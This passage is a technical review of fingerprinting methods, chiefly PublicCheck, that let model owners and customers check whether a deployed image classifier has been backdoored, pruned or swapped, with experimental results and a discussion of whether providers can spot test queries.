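| Samples | Secret for as long as the owner reuses them | Secret until a user sends them, then discarded |
| Correct labels | Must be safe from alteration | Must come from a source the user trusts |
| Crafting method | Can be public | Can be public |
| Tester's identity | The owner should look like any other customer | The tester is a customer |

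Le Merrer and Trédan treat the samples as a secret key. Hiding the stored labels matters less, because the provider received the original model and can compute the correct label for any image it sees. The labels mainly need protection from tampering, because a modified model would pass the test if someone replaced them with that model's answers.

The crafting method doesn't need to be secret, and Hoque and colleagues note that earlier frameworks already allowed the provider to know it. The secrecy comes from the owner's random choices, such as the starting photographs.

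The papers cover the tester's identity in less detail. In the test by He and colleagues, the owner sends samples to the same endpoint that serves end users and relies on the images not standing out. But if the owner tests from the account that uploaded the model, the account reveals who is testing, whatever the images look like, so a separate customer account is a sensible precaution. Customers who run a public test already have such accounts.

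Public verification still requires trust. A user with no copy of the original model needs someone else to supply the correct labels, and in *PublicCheck* the owner does. The user no longer has to trust the provider's report about the model but still has to trust the owner's labels. If an owner advertised one model but uploaded a cheaper one and took the labels from it, the cheaper model would pass the test.

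### How PublicCheck makes its samples

*PublicCheck* covers attackers who alter a model in transit or in storage and providers who compress it to save money. Wang and colleagues assume that the deployed service returns only top-1 labels and that attackers may see samples after their release, which the private methods try to prevent. They therefore need to produce new samples easily, and the samples have to look natural.

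#### Changing the code instead of the pixels

Like Kuttichira and colleagues, Wang and colleagues work with the compressed codes of an autoencoder. *PublicCheck* adds noise to an image's code, and the autoencoder's decoder then rebuilds the image. A small change to the code alters the rebuilt image as a whole, for example by making a digit's strokes thicker or a photograph's colours warmer. Wang and colleagues require samples to appear smooth, meaning that they should change in this way, without the grain or speckles that noise in the pixels would cause.

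They use two kinds of autoencoder. For handwritten digits, the code is a short list of numbers, and training encourages each number to control one attribute. The training objective penalises the total correlation,

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q̄(z)),

where q(z) is the actual distribution of codes, q̄(z) is the distribution they would have if their numbers were independent, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is zero when the numbers are independent, so that changing stroke thickness, for instance, need not also change the slant.

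Photographs need longer codes, so the encoder produces many vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. For CIFAR-10, the codebook holds 512 entries of 64 numbers each. Faces get two codebooks, one for shape and style and one for texture and colour. In the published face samples, the noise affects only the texture codes, so the face keeps its shape.

#### Finding the change of label

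For an image with code z and label y, the search looks for the smallest change Δz that makes the classifier give the rebuilt image a different label. It minimises

max(0, log p_y − max log p_c),

where p_y is the probability of the original label for the image rebuilt from z + Δz, and the inner maximum runs over all other classes c. Softmax makes a difference between log-probabilities equal to the difference between the logits, so this is the original class's lead over its closest rival, cut off at zero. With probabilities of 70% and 20% for the top two classes, the lead is 1.25. It reaches zero when the two classes tie.

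The search uses natural evolution strategies, which work without reading the classifier's weights or gradients. It tries many slightly different codes, observes how the lead changes, and moves towards the codes that reduce it. Wang and colleagues call the approach "double-black-box" because both crafting the samples and testing with them work through queries. Whoever crafts the samples needs the classifier's output probabilities, though, while the test needs only top-1 labels.

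After finding the point where the label changes, *PublicCheck* draws random noise centred on it (σ = 0.05 by default) and decodes the results. Some of the decoded images keep the original label and others get a new one. Wang and colleagues call both kinds encysted samples because they enclose the decision boundary from inside and outside. Drawing new noise gives new samples without another search, so a few starting images can yield many samples.

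When samples are crafted through queries, the queries must go to the original model or to a deployed copy that the owner has good reason to trust. If users craft samples on the live service after the provider has modified the model, those samples will record the modified model's answers as correct.

Wang and colleagues also describe a variant for someone who has a substitute for the target model and an attacked version of that substitute. It searches for the smallest noise at which these two models disagree, which resembles MiSentry with only one model in its zoo. The variant raised the detection rate of a single sample by more than 22% on digits and 11% on CIFAR-10. With five samples, both versions detected every attack, so they prefer the one that needs no substitute.

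#### Filtering for smoothness

The last step discards samples that look unnatural. It measures the difference between two images with LPIPS, which feeds both to VGG-16 and compares the network's internal activations, weighting the differences to match human judgements of similarity. For each class, *PublicCheck* takes about ten real reference images and computes their average pairwise distance. It keeps a sample only if the sample is closer than that average to every reference image of its predicted class.

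About 25% of *PublicCheck*'s samples passed, against 1% of the sensitive samples made with He and colleagues' method. The comparison lacks a baseline for the share of ordinary photographs that would pass. Many might fail, since some pairs of reference images must be at least the average distance apart. The comparison supports the claim that *PublicCheck* samples look more natural than sensitive samples, but it doesn't show that they look as natural as a customer's own photographs.

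### How samples reach users

If every customer could download the list of samples, it would soon stop being secret. Wang and colleagues therefore propose using each sample only once, because repeated use gives an attacker more opportunity to prepare for it.

They outline a delivery system in an appendix:

1. The owner registers the model and generates samples, which go into IPFS, a distributed file store where a file's address is a hash of its contents.
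2. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, records the addresses, the owner's details and the time. Nobody can then change a stored file without also changing its address.
3. A user asks for samples and supplies proof of having bought access to the model. The management system fetches the files, embeds a code that identifies the user, and encrypts them with the user's public key.
4. The user decrypts the files and queries the service. When the stock of unused samples runs low, the system generates more.

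If the third step puts the identifying code into the pixels, it could move a sample across the decision boundary it was built to be near, and an intact model would then give the "wrong" label. Putting the code elsewhere in the file, or recording the correct label after embedding it, would avoid this. The delivered file also no longer matches the hash on the blockchain, so the user depends on the management system to deliver the right images. Wang and colleagues present the system as a possibility to explore and don't report testing it.

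### What the tests showed

Wang and colleagues tested four classifiers: a LeNet for MNIST digits, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-100 classifier, and a VGG-16 that labels faces from the FFHQ collection as male or female. They trained the autoencoders on 20% of each dataset and usually took fewer than 20 starting images from the rest.

The attacks were three backdoors: BadNets, TrojanNN and a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Each succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also pruned roughly 15% to 25% of the weights and retrained the networks, which changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points.

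| Images | Backdoors, two samples | Pruning, two samples | Samples that detected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 93% | about 97% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98% | about 98% | 4 |
| FFHQ faces | almost 100% | 98.0% | 5 |

Two ordinary images detected the backdoors less than 10% to 20% of the time, depending on the dataset, so by the usual formula each backdoor changed the label of at most about one ordinary image in ten. Two sensitive samples detected the pruned CIFAR-10 network 84.4% of the time, and even ten did not always detect it.

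A perfect score here means no misses in 1,000 repetitions, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%. The repetitions varied the samples rather than the modified models, so the rates apply only to these particular backdoors and pruned networks. Weaker modifications can give very different results. In the 2026 comparison, for example, the flip rate after last-layer fine-tuning was 2.46%.

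#### Why the second sample helps so much

The detection rate rises sharply from one sample to two. Wang and colleagues varied the noise spread σ and averaged the results across the datasets and attacks.

| Noise spread σ | 1 sample | 2 samples | 2 if independent | 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 87.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 69.2% | 93.6% |
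| 0.5 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 51.4% | 79.8% |

The fourth column is the result of applying the usual formula to the second. The samples behave almost independently with wide noise, but with narrow noise, two samples do much better than independence allows. This would happen if one lay on each side of the boundary, like the pairs that Gao, Tang and colleagues use. But Wang and colleagues describe choosing samples at random, which would often put both on the same side. Either the selection was more balanced than the description suggests, or something else made the samples complement each other. Someone reimplementing the method should probably pair inner and outer samples deliberately.

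#### Results that matter for public testing

A customer may have pictures of only a few classes. When all the starting images came from one class, two samples detected an attack 92.1% of the time, and seven detected it every time. One might expect worse results, because a modification can leave part of the boundary almost unchanged. However, the test covered only backdoors on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

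Crafting samples is also fast enough for an ordinary computer. On a laptop with a graphics processor, a sample that passed the filter took about 2 seconds to craft for digits or CIFAR-10 and 9 seconds for faces. Without the graphics processor, a face sample took about a minute. Training the autoencoder takes hours, but the owner only does it once.

In the most relevant experiment, the attacker trained the modified model on up to 2,000 released samples per class. New *PublicCheck* samples still detected the change as well as before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the random noise, which scatters new samples over parts of the boundary that the released ones didn't cover. When the attacker instead trained on 1,000 sensitive samples per class, more than 80% of new sensitive samples missed the change, about the same share as ordinary training images.

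The result for sensitive samples contradicts that of He and colleagues, whose attacker also trained on sensitive samples but became easier to detect. The two tests used different networks and may have used different numbers of training samples, so neither shows conclusively how well sensitive samples work against an attacker who knows the method. For *PublicCheck*, the experiment supports using each sample only once. It measured only new samples, so it gives no reason to reuse released ones.

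The first preprint and the later version make the same main claim, but with different emphasis. The preprint's title emphasises the "double black-box" design, while the later abstract puts public testing and the dishonest provider first. The later emphasis is harder to support, because tests on modified networks can show that fingerprints crafted without the weights work, but a claim about dishonest providers also depends on how a provider treats the queries.

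### Does the tested model serve everyone?

Every detector here relies on the provider answering test queries with the same model it serves to everyone else. Otherwise, a matching label is not evidence about the model customers use.

Once the owner has ruled out innocent explanations, a differing label shows that something other than the original model answered that query. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that the same model answers every query, so that assumption matters most when the test finds no differing labels.

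The papers defend the premise by arguing that a provider can't tell test queries from ordinary ones, but they mean different things by this.

He and colleagues require a fingerprint to be "hard to be spotted", so they limit pixel changes to keep it visually similar to the original image. This limit only roughly ensures similarity, since people notice some small changes and overlook some large ones. Wang and colleagues found that sensitive samples did not look natural to people despite their small pixel error. Even if people can't recognise a sample by eye, a provider could use other methods to detect it.

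Le Merrer and Trédan treat stealth mostly as a matter of sending few queries. A short list does attract less attention than a long one, but a single query can also stand out. Corner images would stand out, so an owner who needs the test to go unnoticed would have to give them up, despite their good results on MNIST.

*PublicCheck* replaces pixel distance with LPIPS, which better measures how people see images. Its evidence that the queries are indistinguishable consists of example pictures and LPIPS scores, both of which concern human perception. The filter also checks samples one at a time, so it doesn't show whether a batch has the same mix of subjects and styles as ordinary traffic.

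MiSentry's limit on output entropy goes beyond appearance, but matching one statistic leaves open whether the samples match ordinary images in others.

Hoque and colleagues found that fingerprint samples that are more sensitive to modifications are also easier to distinguish from ordinary inputs, so two of the field's requirements conflict. An owner can't choose a detector by its flip rate alone, because that rate was measured on models that handled every query the same way. The flip rate is still the right figure to use if the provider is careless or only trying to save money. If the provider would go to some trouble to pass the test, ordinary photographs sent in larger numbers may be safer, even though each one is less likely to reveal a change.

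#### When an honest provider runs several versions

The premise can also fail without any intent to deceive, because a provider may roll out a new version gradually, sending it only a small share of requests at first. If each request reaches the modified version with probability r, a sample's chance of revealing the modification falls from p to rp. For samples with a flip rate of 90%, two queries detect the modification with 99% probability when every request goes to the modified version. If only 10% of requests do, each query's chance of revealing it falls to 9%, and the owner needs 49 queries.

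More queries help only if the provider chooses the version separately for each request. Many services assign versions by customer or region so that each user gets consistent answers. An owner testing from one account might then always reach the original, no matter how many queries it sends, while other customers get a different version. This may be the best argument for public verification, since customers who test from their own accounts check the version they use. They would have to pool their results to find out how many others are affected.

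A cryptographic proof attached to each customer's answer would remove the need for the premise, if the provider agreed to generate one.
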